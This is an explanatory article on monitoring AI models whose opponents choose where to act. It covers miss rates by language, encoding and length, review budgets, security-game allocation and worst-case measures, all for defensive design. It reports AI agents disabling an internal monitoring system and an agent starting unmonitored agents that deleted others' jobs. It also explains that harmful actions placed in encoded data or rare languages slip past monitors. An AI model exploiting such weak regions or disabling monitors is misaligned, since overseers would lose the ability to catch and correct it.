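# Monitoring AI models that can choose the inputs their monitors cover worst

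## Monitors, review budgets and opponents who choose where to act

AI monitoring is the practice of checking the work of one AI model with a second system. The model that does the work (answering customers, writing code, running commands on a server) is the monitored model. It also goes by the name of untrusted model, because its operator does not take its good behaviour for granted. The monitor is a classifier or another AI model that reads inputs, outputs or actions and flags those that look harmful. Much now rests on such systems. AI monitors, often versions of the developers' own internal models, have become the main oversight of the AI agents that companies run internally, according to monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, a post from the evaluation group Apollo Research. (An agent is a model that acts through tools over many steps.)

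A monitor can do well on average and still do badly on some kinds of input, such as text in a language that hardly appeared in its training data. If nobody is trying to exploit this weakness, it does little damage, because few inputs are of that kind. It does far more damage when someone who wants to get something harmful past the monitor can choose the kind of input. The operator then has to decide where to use a limited number of extra checks, knowing that the other side may adapt to the decision.

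### How a monitor fits around a model

When the model answers or acts on a request, the monitor scores how harmful the case looks. It flags every case that scores above a threshold the operator sets and passes the rest. Some monitors work fast enough to block a flagged action before it takes effect, while others read the record afterwards and raise an alert. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers asynchronous monitoring and blocking interventions, such as sandboxes and blocking classifiers, under separate headings.

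Monitors also differ in what they read. The OpenAI paper *Monitoring Monitorability* lists the prompt, the agent's actions, its final output, its internal neural activations and its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). Each of these gives only a partial view. For example, neither a chain of thought nor a list of actions shows the whole computation behind an answer.

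Reading everything with the best available model would be expensive, so large developers arrange their monitors in stages. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes one such arrangement. Small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. They escalate possible problems to automated investigators, which use more computing power and examine tool actions, available reasoning and the full sequence of activity. When the system identifies a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. By late October the design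 had four automated layers before the human response. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists them as activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation.

In staged monitoring, a harmful case that the cheapest layer passes never reaches the better layers unless someone also reviews unflagged cases. OpenAI lists audits of current internal traffic among its methods for evaluating the system, and an audit can fill this gap if it includes passed cases.

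### Regions, error rates and coverage

A *region* is a recognisable part of the input space, such as a language, script, encoding, format or length band. Software must be able to tell which cases belong to a region so that an operator can treat them differently. "Input" here means whatever the monitor reads, including the monitored model's own outputs and actions.

The *miss rate* in a region, or false negative rate, is the share of harmful cases there that the monitor fails to flag. The *false-alarm rate*, or false positive rate, is the share of harmless cases that it flags. When harm is rare, the share of flags that are false can be much higher than the false-alarm rate. Suppose that 10 requests in 100,000 are harmful and that the monitor catches all ten at a false-alarm rate of 1%. It raises about 1,010 flags, and about 1,000 of them are false.

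Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms, and on hard material it can add a great many. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, tested a guard that combined fixed rules with a language model's risk scores on 125 actions by coding agents, most of them ambiguous, disguised or deceptively alarming. To miss no dangerous action, the guard had to flag practically every safe one. The set is small and one person labelled it, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary traffic. Turan also had a language model label the actions in three roles (cautious, pragmatic and strict about compliance) and found only moderate agreement between them, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Operators who disagree about what counts as harm will therefore report different miss rates for the same monitor.

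Often nobody knows how many harmful cases there were, so developers measure one monitor against another. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude models assess each conversation right after responding. On Claude Fable 5, at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The remaining 22% is a miss rate relative to the stronger classifier, so it doesn't include harm that both systems overlook. If both are weak in the same language, the measured miss rate for that language will be lower than the true one.

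The *review budget* is the number of cases per day that people, or a stronger and costlier model, can examine after the monitor has run. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises operators to convert error rates into an expected number of cases in the queue, because they can't judge the workload from a percentage alone. At 100,000 mostly harmless requests a day, each percentage point of false alarms adds about 1,000 reviews a day if people check every flag. People may review only a tiny fraction of the traffic. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported in March 2026 that OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents had processed tens of millions of trajectories (records of an agent's steps) in five months. About 1,000 conversations, roughly seven a day, had triggered moderate-severity alerts and gone to staff for review. Many of those came from OpenAI's deliberate tests.

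A review budget is the number of cases reviewers can check carefully, which is smaller than the number they can click through. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer. When the queue exceeds that load, the operator should slow the system down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. The paper also recommends slipping known-bad outputs into the queue to measure how many the reviewers catch.

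Turan simulated an overloaded reviewer. In one version, the reviewer is perfectly reliable for the first 25 cases, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further case, down to a floor of 20%. Sending every action to this reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while sending only 64% of actions let 42% through. Turan assumed the fatigue curve and did not fit it to real people, so the results don't show how fast reviewers tire. But if attention does decline with load, a larger queue can make a system less safe.

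*Coverage* is the probability that a case which the monitor passed in a given region gets a review anyway. These extra reviews exist to catch the monitor's misses. Write *m* for the miss rate in a region and *c* for the coverage there. If the reviewer recognises harm every time, a harmful case in that region gets through with probability *m* × (1 − *c*): the monitor has to miss it, and the reviewer has to look elsewhere. (Other authors use the word differently. For Turan coverage is the share of actions that the guard decides without a human, and for monika_j and Hobbhahn it means having monitors in every internal deployment context.)

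### Who the opponent may be

An opponent is a person or model that aims to cause harm without being flagged and can choose where to attempt it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets safeguards for released models against misuse and misalignment. The opponent is a person using the model in cases of misuse, and could be the model itself in cases of misalignment, meaning aims or behaviour that the developers did not intend.

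Some of these opponents are human. Zhang and colleagues describe a campaign that Anthropic reported in late 2025, in which suspected state-sponsored attackers used its coding agent to try to break into roughly thirty organisations. Criminal groups and hacktivists have since run similar campaigns. Such users can switch to another language or format with almost no effort, and they learn from a refusal or a block that an attempt has failed. Airport security has long faced the same problem. In *AI for Social Impact*, Perrault, Fang and colleagues (2020) describe models of passenger screening in which an attacker poses as a traveller and arrives when the chance of detection is lowest, such as when the checkpoint is busy.

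The case for treating the monitored model as an opponent depends on more assumptions. A model with aims of its own could put a harmful action into whatever language or format the monitor reads worst if it knew which one that was, but it might lack such aims or that knowledge. SecurityBrief New Zealand noted that no real conversation in OpenAI's five months of monitoring had reached the highest severity level, which covers behaviour such as coherent scheming. That is only modest reassurance, because the record excludes anything the monitor missed. In October 2026, OpenAI said that its agents had disabled parts of an internal monitoring system (Rao, 2026, *OpenAI agents disabled internal misbehavior monitoring system*). The incidents are evidence that models sometimes act against a monitor, but they do not establish that models search for its weak regions, or that they do so for lasting aims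 of their own. Preparing for that possibility is a precaution that also helps against human users.

A monitor can also do worse in use than in testing when there is no opponent. This can happen because of distribution shift, which means that the inputs that arrive differ from the ones the developers used for training and testing. Suppose a service opens in a new country and its traffic in a rare language doubles from 3,000 requests a day to 6,000. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and the monitor misses 15% of harm in that language, the misses rise from 0.45 a day to 0.9. The operator can measure the new mix of traffic, retrain the monitor and expect the improvement to last, because the new users did not choose their language because of the monitor and will not switch once it improves.

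An opponent may well switch to sending harmful requests where the monitor's miss rate is high, and move them again when the operator repairs that region but leaves another weak. Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* that designers who treat filtering poisoned training data as static classification give adversaries a reason to craft inputs that fall below the detection threshold.

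### A service with five regions

In a hypothetical example, a service handles 100,000 requests a day, and its operator can pay for 2,000 reviews a day.

| Region | Contents | Share of traffic | Requests per day | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | English prose | 80% | 80,000 | 2% |
| B | Other widely used languages | 14% | 14,000 | 4% |
| C | Rare languages | 3% | 3,000 | 15% |
| D | Encoded or structured data | 2% | 2,000 | 30% |
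| E | Very long inputs | 1% | 1,000 | 20% |

The example makes several simplifying assumptions. The monitor blocks whatever it flags, which leaves the whole review budget for cases it passed. Every request belongs to exactly one region, although a very long document in a rare language would belong to two. Reviewers always recognise harm, although Turan points out that real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh.

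If the operator draws the 2,000 reviews at random from all passed traffic, coverage is about 2% in every region. A harmful request then gets through with probability 0.30 × 0.98, or 29.4%, in region D and just under 2% in region A. The operator could instead use all 2,000 reviews on D, which would cover every passed request there but leave the other four regions with no reviews. Regions C, D and E together receive 6,000 requests a day, about three times what the reviewers can read, so the operator cannot review all the weak regions in full.

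The best division depends on how the opponent responds to it, and the standard game-theory model for such problems is the *security game*. A defender with limited resources commits to a randomised allocation of protection across a set of targets. An attacker observes the allocation and then picks a target. In Perrault and colleagues' version, the attacker's expected payoff from target *i* is *c*ᵢ times the payoff for attacking it when protected, plus (1 − *c*ᵢ) times the payoff for attacking it when unprotected, where *c*ᵢ is the probability of protection. The attacker picks the target with the highest expected payoff, and the defender looks for the allocation that gives the best result given that response. Police at Los Angeles airport began planning terminal patrols this way in 2007. Randomising helps because someone who watches the airport for weeks can learn how often patrols visit each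 terminal, but not where they will be tomorrow. In the invented service, the targets are the five regions and the resource is the 2,000 reviews; finding the best allocation is a small optimisation problem. Kim and colleagues propose the same model for AI oversight with limited reviewers, where the adversary can be a real attacker or a stand-in for uncertainty about where failures will occur. In discussing audits of training feedback, they concede that no opponent is likely to observe the whole policy. They keep the assumption because it is conservative, and a policy that withstands a partial leak will probably also hold up in milder conditions.

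## Why an average miss rate misleads when the opponent chooses

The monitor in the five-region example has an average miss rate of 3.4%, which is the sum of each region's miss rate multiplied by its share of traffic. English prose contributes 1.60 percentage points, other widely used languages 0.56, rare languages 0.45, encoded or structured data 0.60 and very long inputs 0.20. The worst-region miss rate is 30%, in region D (encoded or structured data). The monitor would miss about three of 100 harmful requests if they arrived in the same proportions as ordinary traffic, but 30 if someone sent them all as encoded data.

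Write *w*ᵢ for region *i*'s share of traffic and *m*ᵢ for its miss rate. Then:

- average miss rate = Σ *w*ᵢ*m*ᵢ
- worst-region miss rate = max *m*ᵢ

The two formulas differ only in what they assume about where harm occurs. If a share *a*ᵢ of all harmful cases falls in region *i*, the monitor misses a fraction Σ *a*ᵢ*m*ᵢ of them. The average miss rate sets every *a*ᵢ equal to *w*ᵢ, which assumes that attackers use the same mix of languages and formats as ordinary customers. An opponent who knows the miss rates will choose the *a*ᵢ that maximize the sum. Because the sum is a weighted mean, it is largest when every harmful case falls in the region with the highest miss rate.

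Even with no opponent, traffic shares can be the wrong weights, because accidental harm may be more common in some regions than in others. If region D held 10% of the harmful cases instead of 2%, and the rest were split among the other regions in proportion to their traffic, the monitor would miss 5.6% of harmful cases overall.

The choice of measure also affects which repairs look worthwhile. Halving the miss rate for English prose, from 2% to 1%, would lower the average from 3.4% to 2.6% but leave the worst region at 30%. Halving the rate for encoded data would lower the average only to 3.1%, but the worst-region rate would fall to 20%, which is the rate for very long inputs. A team that judges itself by the average will therefore work on English first. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, found a similar split when they calculated how best to protect a set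 of sites. Against chance events, the defender should concentrate money on the sites where it has the most impact. Against an adversary, the defender should spread it to reduce the possible damage at the most vulnerable sites. Neither solution matched the common practice of dividing money in proportion.

Van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023) point out in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* that in ordinary machine learning, too, a single average over a test set can hide poor performance on small subgroups, which are also the hardest to measure because they have so few test cases.

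### When the two measures rank monitors differently

Suppose the operator could switch to a second monitor that misses 6% of harm in every region and raises just as many false alarms as the first. The first monitor looks better on average, with a miss rate of 3.4%, but an opponent who can choose the region can raise that rate to 30%, five times the second monitor's. Switching would add two or three misses for every 100 harmful cases that occur by accident, but prevent 24 for every 100 that come from an opponent who has found region D.

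Published scores for real monitors show a similar reversal. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) compares several safety classifiers on harmful prompts in 40 languages. It gives F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful cases a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct. WildGuard-7B has a slightly higher average than LlamaGuard4-12B, at 43.9 out of 100 compared with 41.7. But WildGuard scores 93.9 in English and only 17.3 in Arabic, while LlamaGuard4's lowest listed score is 29.5, in Spanish.

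That average gives all 40 languages equal weight. On a service with mostly English traffic, weighting the scores by traffic would make WildGuard's lead much larger, because LlamaGuard4 scores only 37.6 in English. The operator would then have an even stronger reason to pick WildGuard, despite its lower minimum.

However, an F1 score alone does not determine the miss rate. An F1 of 17.3 could come from a miss rate of about 90% with hardly any false alarms, or from a miss rate near zero with very many. The report also pools 30 of the languages into one figure, so either classifier may do worse on some language than the table shows. The scores show that the ranking depends on the measure, but not which classifier an opponent could get past more easily.

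Some monitors perform nearly equally well across inputs, so their average is not very misleading. *IndicGuard* (2026) reports that its safety classifier for English and ten Indian languages has a mean F1 of 0.88 for user prompts, on a scale of 0 to 1, and that English scores only 0.012 above the mean of the other ten. For a monitor like this, using the average instead of the worst case makes little difference across the tested languages, though it might still matter for formats or lengths that the test left out.

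### Measures between the average and the worst region

An operator may want protection against a change in traffic without assuming that every harmful request will land in the weakest region. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) offers a measure for this purpose, which is the model's performance on the group of cases where it does worst, among all groups that make up at least a fraction α of the data.

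The definition uses a set of attributes, *Z*, such as language, length and format. Let *P* be the distribution of these attributes in the data. A distribution *Q* counts as a subpopulation if *P* = *aQ* + (1 − *a*)*Q*′ for some *a* of at least α. This means that *Q* describes at least a fraction α of the data, and *Q*′ describes the rest. The worst-case subpopulation performance, *W*(α), is the highest average loss over all such *Q*. Loss can be any score for error. For a monitor tested on harmful cases, it can be 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch, so a group's average loss is its miss rate.

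In the running example, *Z* is the region, and the harmful test cases follow the same distribution as traffic. At α = 1, the only subpopulation is the whole data set, and *W* is the average, 3.4%. At α = 0.05, the worst subpopulation contains all of region D (2% of traffic), all of region E (1%) and two thirds of region C (2%). Its miss rate is (2 × 30% + 1 × 20% + 2 × 15%) / 5, or 22%. At α = 0.02, the worst subpopulation is region D alone, and *W* is 30%.

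| Minimum share of the data (α) | First monitor | Second monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4% | 6% |
| 0.20 | 9.1% | 6% |
| 0.10 | 14.1% | 6% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 6% |
| 0.02 | 30% | 6% |

The second monitor does better for every α below about 0.35, so an operator who worries about any group smaller than a third of the traffic should prefer it.

*W*(α) is the same quantity as conditional value-at-risk, a standard measure of financial risk defined as the average loss in the worst fraction α of outcomes. This makes it easy to compute without searching through all possible subpopulations. If η is the threshold that separates the worst fraction α from the rest, *W*(α) equals η plus the average excess over η divided by α. The average is over all traffic, and losses below η count as zero excess. At α = 0.05 the threshold is 15%, the miss rate of region C. Region D exceeds it by 15 points on 2% of traffic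 and region E by 5 points on 1%, so the average excess is 0.35 points. Dividing by 0.05 gives 7, and adding 15 gives 22% again.

An operator who doesn't know which α to pick can instead set a maximum acceptable loss and find the smallest α at which *W*(α) stays within it. Li and colleagues call this value, α*, a certificate of robustness. With a limit of 10%, the first monitor has an α* of about 0.17, so any group making up at least about 17% of the traffic has a miss rate of 10% or less, but some smaller groups exceed 10%. The second monitor stays within the limit for groups of every size. A smaller α* is better because it means that only small parts of the traffic can exceed the limit.

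With five named regions, all of this takes a few lines of arithmetic. It gets harder when the attributes are continuous or numerous, as with length, the mix of languages in a document and the nesting of formats. A test then shows only whether the monitor caught each individual case, and never the underlying miss rate for cases of exactly that kind. Li and colleagues handle this with a two-stage estimate:

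1. Split the test data. On one part, train a model to predict the loss from the attributes. Any standard machine learning method will do.
2. On the other part, use these predictions to find the worst fraction α of cases and average their predicted losses. Then add a correction, the average gap between actual and predicted loss among those cases, so that errors in the first stage do less damage.

The procedure then swaps the roles of the parts and averages the results, so every case is used in both stages. Under certain technical conditions, it also gives a confidence interval.

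The method's main attraction is that it can find weak combinations nobody listed in advance. In the satellite images that Li and colleagues used for one experiment, a standard model's performance was similar across years and across regions of the world, but varied substantially across combinations of the two. A monitor could likewise perform acceptably on long inputs and on rare languages, but badly on long inputs in rare languages. But the method can find such weaknesses only along the attributes in *Z*. If *Z* leaves out the format, a weakness confined to one format will show up only to the extent that format correlates with something in *Z*.

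In the satellite experiment, average and worst-case losses also ranked the classifiers differently, and the worst-case ranking better predicted performance on later pictures. Li and colleagues compared four image classifiers on pictures from before 2013, where their accuracy was nearly the same, at 59% to 61%. DenseNet IRM had the lowest average loss, 2.44, against 2.78 for CLIP WiSE-FT, but CLIP WiSE-FT did much better on the worst subpopulations. CLIP WiSE-FT also did better on pictures from 2016 to 2018, both overall and on images from Africa, where all four classifiers did worst. Its loss on the African images was 3.08, against 4.46 for DenseNet IRM.

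In a second experiment, on predicting doses of the blood thinner warfarin, the measure gave no reason to change the usual choice of model. A simple linear model matched three alternatives at every group size, although losses on the worst 5% of patients were as much as six times the average. So a worst-case test sometimes confirms the ranking that the average gives, and it takes little extra work once the test data exist. But neither experiment involved an opponent. The satellite pictures changed over time, but nobody changed them to fool a classifier.

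The minimum share α becomes a problem when there is an opponent, because it implies a limit on how concentrated harm can be. If a subpopulation must make up at least a fraction α of the data, no region's share of the harmful cases can exceed its normal share divided by α. At α = 0.05, region D can receive at most 20 times its normal 2%, or 40% of the harmful cases. That limit may be more than high enough for an accidental shift in traffic, but an opponent can send all of its harmful requests to region D, or to a region that customers hardly ever use.

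Suppose that 0.1% of the traffic was counted as English prose but is actually in a rare format where the monitor misses 90% of harm. Correcting for this raises the average miss rate from 3.4% to 3.5% and *W*(0.05) from 22% to 23.5%. Both changes are small, but an opponent who finds the format can get 90% of harmful requests past the monitor. If the format never occurs in the data, no choice of α can reveal it, because every subpopulation is a reweighting of cases already there. To defend against an opponent who chooses inputs, an operator has to test kinds of input that customers do not send and look at the highest miss rate among them. *W*(α) is still useful for accidental shifts, and the operator can also use it to see whether a monitor's weakness is limited to a small part of the traffic or extends over much of it.

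### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

One objection to planning around the maximum miss rate is that real opponents can seldom exploit it fully. Many won't know which region is weakest, some will use whatever language they speak, and others will make mistakes. If the operator gives up accuracy on ordinary traffic to guard against an ideal attacker who never appears, the monitor will miss more harm in total.

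Shan and Zhuang (2013), in *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*, tested how damaging this mistake would be in a model of counter-terrorism spending. A government divides $675 million among 47 US urban areas. With probability *q* the attacker is strategic and responds to the defences as in a security game. Otherwise he picks targets according to fixed probabilities, whatever the government does.

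In one of their illustrations, the non-strategic attacker is equally likely to hit New York or Chicago. A government that plans only for him protects those two cities and expects to lose $7.5 million in property. If the attacker is strategic, he hits undefended San Francisco instead, at a cost of $57 million. A government that plans for the strategic attacker spreads its money over six cities and expects to lose about $21 million whichever type it faces. Compared with the first plan, it loses $13 million more if the attacker is non-strategic and $36 million less if he is strategic. The two plans have equal expected losses when the attacker has a 73% chance of being non-strategic.

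Across the main illustrations the break-even point was 73% or higher. It stayed above 58% when Shan and Zhuang varied the budget, though they acknowledge that it can drop below 50% in extreme cases. These percentages depend on the values of American cities and on an assumed formula for how spending reduces an attack's chance of success, so they say nothing directly about monitors. But the same kind of calculation works for a monitor. If a fraction *q* of harmful cases comes from opponents who find the weakest region, and the rest are spread like ordinary traffic, then:

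expected miss rate = *q* × max *m*ᵢ + (1 − *q*) × Σ *w*ᵢ*m*ᵢ

For the first monitor this is *q* × 30% + (1 − *q*) × 3.4%. For the second it is always 6%. The two are equal when *q* is just under 10%, so the operator should prefer the flat monitor if more than about one harmful case in ten comes from a capable chooser. This assumes that every harmful case is equally bad. If deliberate attacks do more damage than accidents, *q* should be their share of the expected damage, and the flat monitor can then be the better choice even when attacks make up far less than a tenth of the cases.

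Li and colleagues describe a similar mixture, with *W*(α) in place of the maximum. They concede that their measure may be too conservative when the attributes have a natural structure. The worst 5% of cases might combine very long English documents with short messages in a rare language, and an ordinary change in traffic would rarely increase only those two. This is a fair reason to relax the measure for accidental shifts, but a weaker reason when there is an opponent, who can use both kinds of input or only the worse one.

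Another way to avoid the maximum is to weight the average by where past attacks occurred. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives an invented example where this goes wrong. Attacks of type A succeeded 46% of the time and attacks of type B only 11%, so the defender concludes that A is the greater weakness. But skilled attackers made most of the attempts at A, and unskilled attackers made most of the attempts at B. Skilled attackers succeeded 91% of the time at B and 50% at A, while unskilled attackers succeeded 10% of the time at B and 5% at A. B was easier for both groups, so a defender who strengthened A would push attackers towards B.

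The same thing could happen with incident records from a monitor, if the more skilled users happened to prefer one language. Testing the monitor on the same set of harmful cases in every region avoids this problem, but the operator still won't know where attackers will go next. Brown and Cox argue that experts often can't estimate this either, because attackers act on information that the defender lacks and may react to the defender's own risk estimates. They accept probability-weighted risk for earthquakes and engineered systems. For attackers who study the defences, they recommend listing the attack probabilities that seem possible and choosing the option whose highest expected loss across that list is smallest. This rule gives the average miss rate if the list contains only the traffic shares, and the worst-region rate if it contains every possible distribution.

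Evidence from payment cards is mixed on whether opponents move when a defender strengthens one route. Chip cards made fraud harder in shops but did nothing for remote purchases. In many countries, fraud on remote purchases rose sharply right after the switch to chips. In the United States, it rose only gradually over a decade, according to the Kansas City Fed (2025), one of the regional banks of the US central bank. The Kansas City Fed also reports that some of the countries with a sharp rise later reduced this fraud with better tools for remote payments. Opponents can thus be slower to move than the worst case assumes, though the delay may be shorter with AI models, because their users can easily switch language or format.

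A chooser can also be easier to defend against than chance, because the defender can work out where it will attack. *Risk analysis beyond vulnerability and resilience* (2019) compares the two using expected property losses in ten cities, a few of which hold most of the value. Its measure of how much defence helps averaged 53% against an attacker who picks the most valuable undefended city, and under 9% against random attacks, which mostly land where there is no defence. Similarly, repairing region D in the running example changes the outcome for every request a chooser would have sent there, but for only about 2% of accidental harm. The opponent can still switch to very long inputs, the next-weakest region, and get 20% through, which limits the gain from the repair.

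### Choosing a measure for each kind of threat

For accidental errors, the average miss rate is the right measure. A coding agent that deletes the wrong files because it misread an instruction did not choose the format of its command to exploit the monitor's weaknesses. The average should weight each region by its share of such errors, or by its share of traffic if the operator has no better estimate.

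The average miss rate also applies to opponents who cannot choose their inputs, provided that as a group they are spread across the regions like other users. If a user can reach the model only through a form that accepts short English text, the relevant miss rate for that user is region A's 2%. This restriction protects the operator only if the user cannot get around it.

If opponents can choose their inputs but don't know the miss rates, the average may still understate the risk. It is about right if they stick to the languages and formats they would use anyway. But if they pick one of the five regions at random, their expected miss rate is the plain mean of the five, 14.2%, which is more than four times the traffic-weighted average. The plain mean is higher because it gives small regions where the monitor is weak as much weight as English prose. An opponent who can try several regions and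 see what gets blocked will do better still.

Test results from ordinary attacks have the same limitation. *Why Formal Monitors Fail* (2026) proposes a pre-deployment test that uses the natural variety of an AI agent's attacks to predict how well monitors built on fixed patterns will cover them. An adversary who knows about the test could change its behaviour, and the paper treats this as a separate threat that calls for repeated evaluation. A good score on naturally occurring attacks is still an average-case result, even if every case in the test was malicious.

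Most public services face a mix of accidents, careless misusers and a few determined opponents, so the mixture with *q* fits them best. Nobody can measure *q* precisely, so an operator should consider both the average and the worst-region rate, and try a range of values for *q*. Suppose the operator of the example service knows only that *q* is between 5% and 30%. At 5%, the first monitor misses 4.7% of harm, which is 1.3 percentage points less than the flat monitor misses. At 30%, it misses 11.4%, which is 5.4 points more. The flat monitor is the safer choice unless the operator has good reason to think *q* is near the bottom of that range.

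## Dividing inputs into regions and measuring each one

The five-region example assumed the miss rates were known. A real operator has to decide where each region begins and ends, then measure its miss rate. A low average miss rate can hide a weak spot if the region is too broad. If the regions are too narrow, there will be too many to test properly.

### Drawing the regions

An operator can start by listing the ways in which inputs differ that might affect the monitor. Seven axes cover most of them.

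| Axis | Examples | How software can recognise the region |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Swahili, Turkish | A language identifier, though these do poorly on very short texts |
| Script | Hindi in Devanagari, Hindi in Latin letters | Character codes |
| Mixture of languages | A Turkish request in an otherwise English agent log | Language identification on each part separately |
| Encoding | Text that people can read only after decoding | A standard decoder that returns readable text |
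| Format | Source code, tables, structured data | A parser that accepts the input |
| Length | Under 1,000 tokens, over 10,000 tokens | A token count |
| Deployment surface | Public chat, programming interface, internal coding agent | Account and product records |

When dividing inputs by language, it is easy to overlook script and the mixing of languages. Astroware AI's technical report *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a safety classifier for 46 languages. The company instructed its translation models to write Hindi only in Devanagari. Many people type Hindi in Latin letters, and test data written only in Devanagari doesn't show how a monitor handles their inputs.

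Agents often work with a mix of languages, because a user may write in Turkish while the tool outputs and the agent's notes stay in English. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) tested monitors in this situation. The verdict changes that exceeded random noise occurred on steps where the agent's reasoning restated the request in English, so the monitors may have reacted partly to the mismatch between languages. A conversation entirely in Turkish could give a different result, so it needs its own test.

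Software has to recognise each region at run time, so a region can be defined as "more than 10,000 tokens" but not as "sarcastic requests", though sarcastic requests can still appear among the test cases for every region. The sorting software makes mistakes, so the operator should run known examples through it and count the errors. If it mistakes a tenth of Swahili requests for English, those requests get the coverage intended for English. When an input matches two regions, a cautious rule puts it in the one with the higher miss rate.

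The list also needs an "everything else" region for inputs that match no rule. Ordinary customers seldom send such inputs, but an opponent may look for a kind that nobody thought to list. Tests of this region will always be incomplete because nobody can draw a fair sample of unforeseen inputs. One rough check is to leave a few languages and formats out of the monitor's training and then test it on them. Without such evidence, the operator should assume a miss rate at least as high as the worst one measured elsewhere. The region may receive so little traffic that reviewers can check all of it. If it received 0.3% of the traffic in the example service, the budget of 2,000 reviews could cover all 300 daily requests.

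### Traffic that no monitor reads

Some traffic never reaches a monitor, so its miss rate is 100% however good the monitor is. This traffic belongs on the list as a separate region.

Between May 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic's blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not cover one large region of inputs, the traffic through its human feedback platforms, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Roughly 50,000 contractors generated about 133 million exchanges on these platforms in that time. A setting intended for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of flagged traffic. When Anthropic published a risk report in February 2026, the gap was still open, and the company had not thought of these platforms as a source of risk. It later acknowledged that a malicious person could probably have got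 a job with one of the contractor firms.

Anthropic then had one of its models check every message people sent in that period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate testing. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is fairly good evidence that little harm occurred, although the model will have missed some cases. But even a careful test of the classifiers during those eleven months would have left out the contractors' traffic. Anthropic now thinks it more likely that it has other gaps of this kind that it doesn't know about.

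Monitoring of internal use can have gaps too. Anthropic's August risk report, as quoted by thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), says that the company's offline monitoring, which reads records after the fact, still does not cover all employees or all usage in clusters with very sensitive resources. In one incident there, an employee who was not covered gave an agent an open-ended task, and the agent started other agents that were not monitored either. Anthropic noticed only because the agent deleted other people's jobs, apparently by accident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), from the end of August, reports that offline monitoring now covers most other internal use of agents, and that the company had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, and only afterwards.

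A monitor that reads only a sample of a region leaves most of it unread. If the monitor reads a share *s* of the cases and misses a fraction *m* of the harm in those, its miss rate for the region is 1 − *s*(1 − *m*). A monitor that reads one transcript in ten and misses 5% of the harm in those misses 90.5% of the harm in the region.

Most safety classifiers accept at most 1,024 or 2,048 tokens at once, according to *HaloGuard 1.0*, so an operator who truncates longer inputs leaves the rest unmonitored. Astroware instead classifies overlapping stretches of the text and flags the whole input if any stretch looks harmful. With stretches of 4,096 tokens that each overlap the next by half, an input of 10,000 tokens takes about four passes. Each pass can raise a false alarm, so a 1% false-alarm rate per pass becomes 3.9% for the whole input if the passes err independently. However the operator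 handles long inputs, one boundary between length regions should be at the longest input the monitor can process in a single pass.

Testing the monitor won't reveal traffic it never receives, because every test case is sent to it. To measure that traffic, the operator has to subtract the number of requests the monitor scored from the number the model handled, for each product and type of account. This requires complete logs, which even large developers may lack. Anthropic's plan for an "eyes on everything" state, as quoted by thezvi, is to collect and keep logs of all critical AI development activities and have AI analyse them, but the company has not reached that state yet.

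### From 2,000 cells to about 50 regions

The number of combinations, or cells, grows quickly as axes are added. Forty languages, ten formats and five length bands make 2,000 cells, and adding three deployment surfaces would make 6,000.

Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, describe the same difficulty with models that predict hospital patients' outcomes. They divided patients by one attribute at a time, because combining age, sex and ethnicity would have created more groups with fewer patients in each. Some estimates were still imprecise. They scored predictions of death in hospital on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.81 to 0.83 for all patients, but from 0.64 to 0.80 for those aged 18 to 30. That age group had more than 24,000 patients, but fewer than 1%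 of them died. A region with heavy traffic can likewise give an imprecise estimate of the miss rate if it contains few harmful cases.

To get from 2,000 cells to a manageable number, an operator can work in four steps:

1. Remove the cells that cannot occur. Of the 31 changes of format and encoding that Astroware applied to its training data, 11 work only with Latin letters.
2. Vary one axis at a time. Starting from short English prose, this means testing 39 other languages, 9 other formats and 4 other lengths, or 53 cells with the starting point.
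3. Combine the values that look weak. Six weak languages, three weak formats and two weak lengths form 36 pairs. A pair needs its own region if its miss rate is well above what its parts would predict. If rare languages have a miss rate of 15% and very long inputs 20%, and the two weaknesses act independently, the prediction for very long inputs in rare languages is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32%.
4. Merge the rest. Cells can share a region if they have similar miss rates and the operator would treat them the same way.

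This procedure can miss a weak combination if both of its parts look fine on their own. Testing a random sample of the untested cells gives some protection, as does the two-stage estimate by Li and colleagues, which can point to weak combinations that nobody listed. Pfohl and colleagues mention the option of fitting a statistical model to all the results so that each small group's estimate draws on data from the others.

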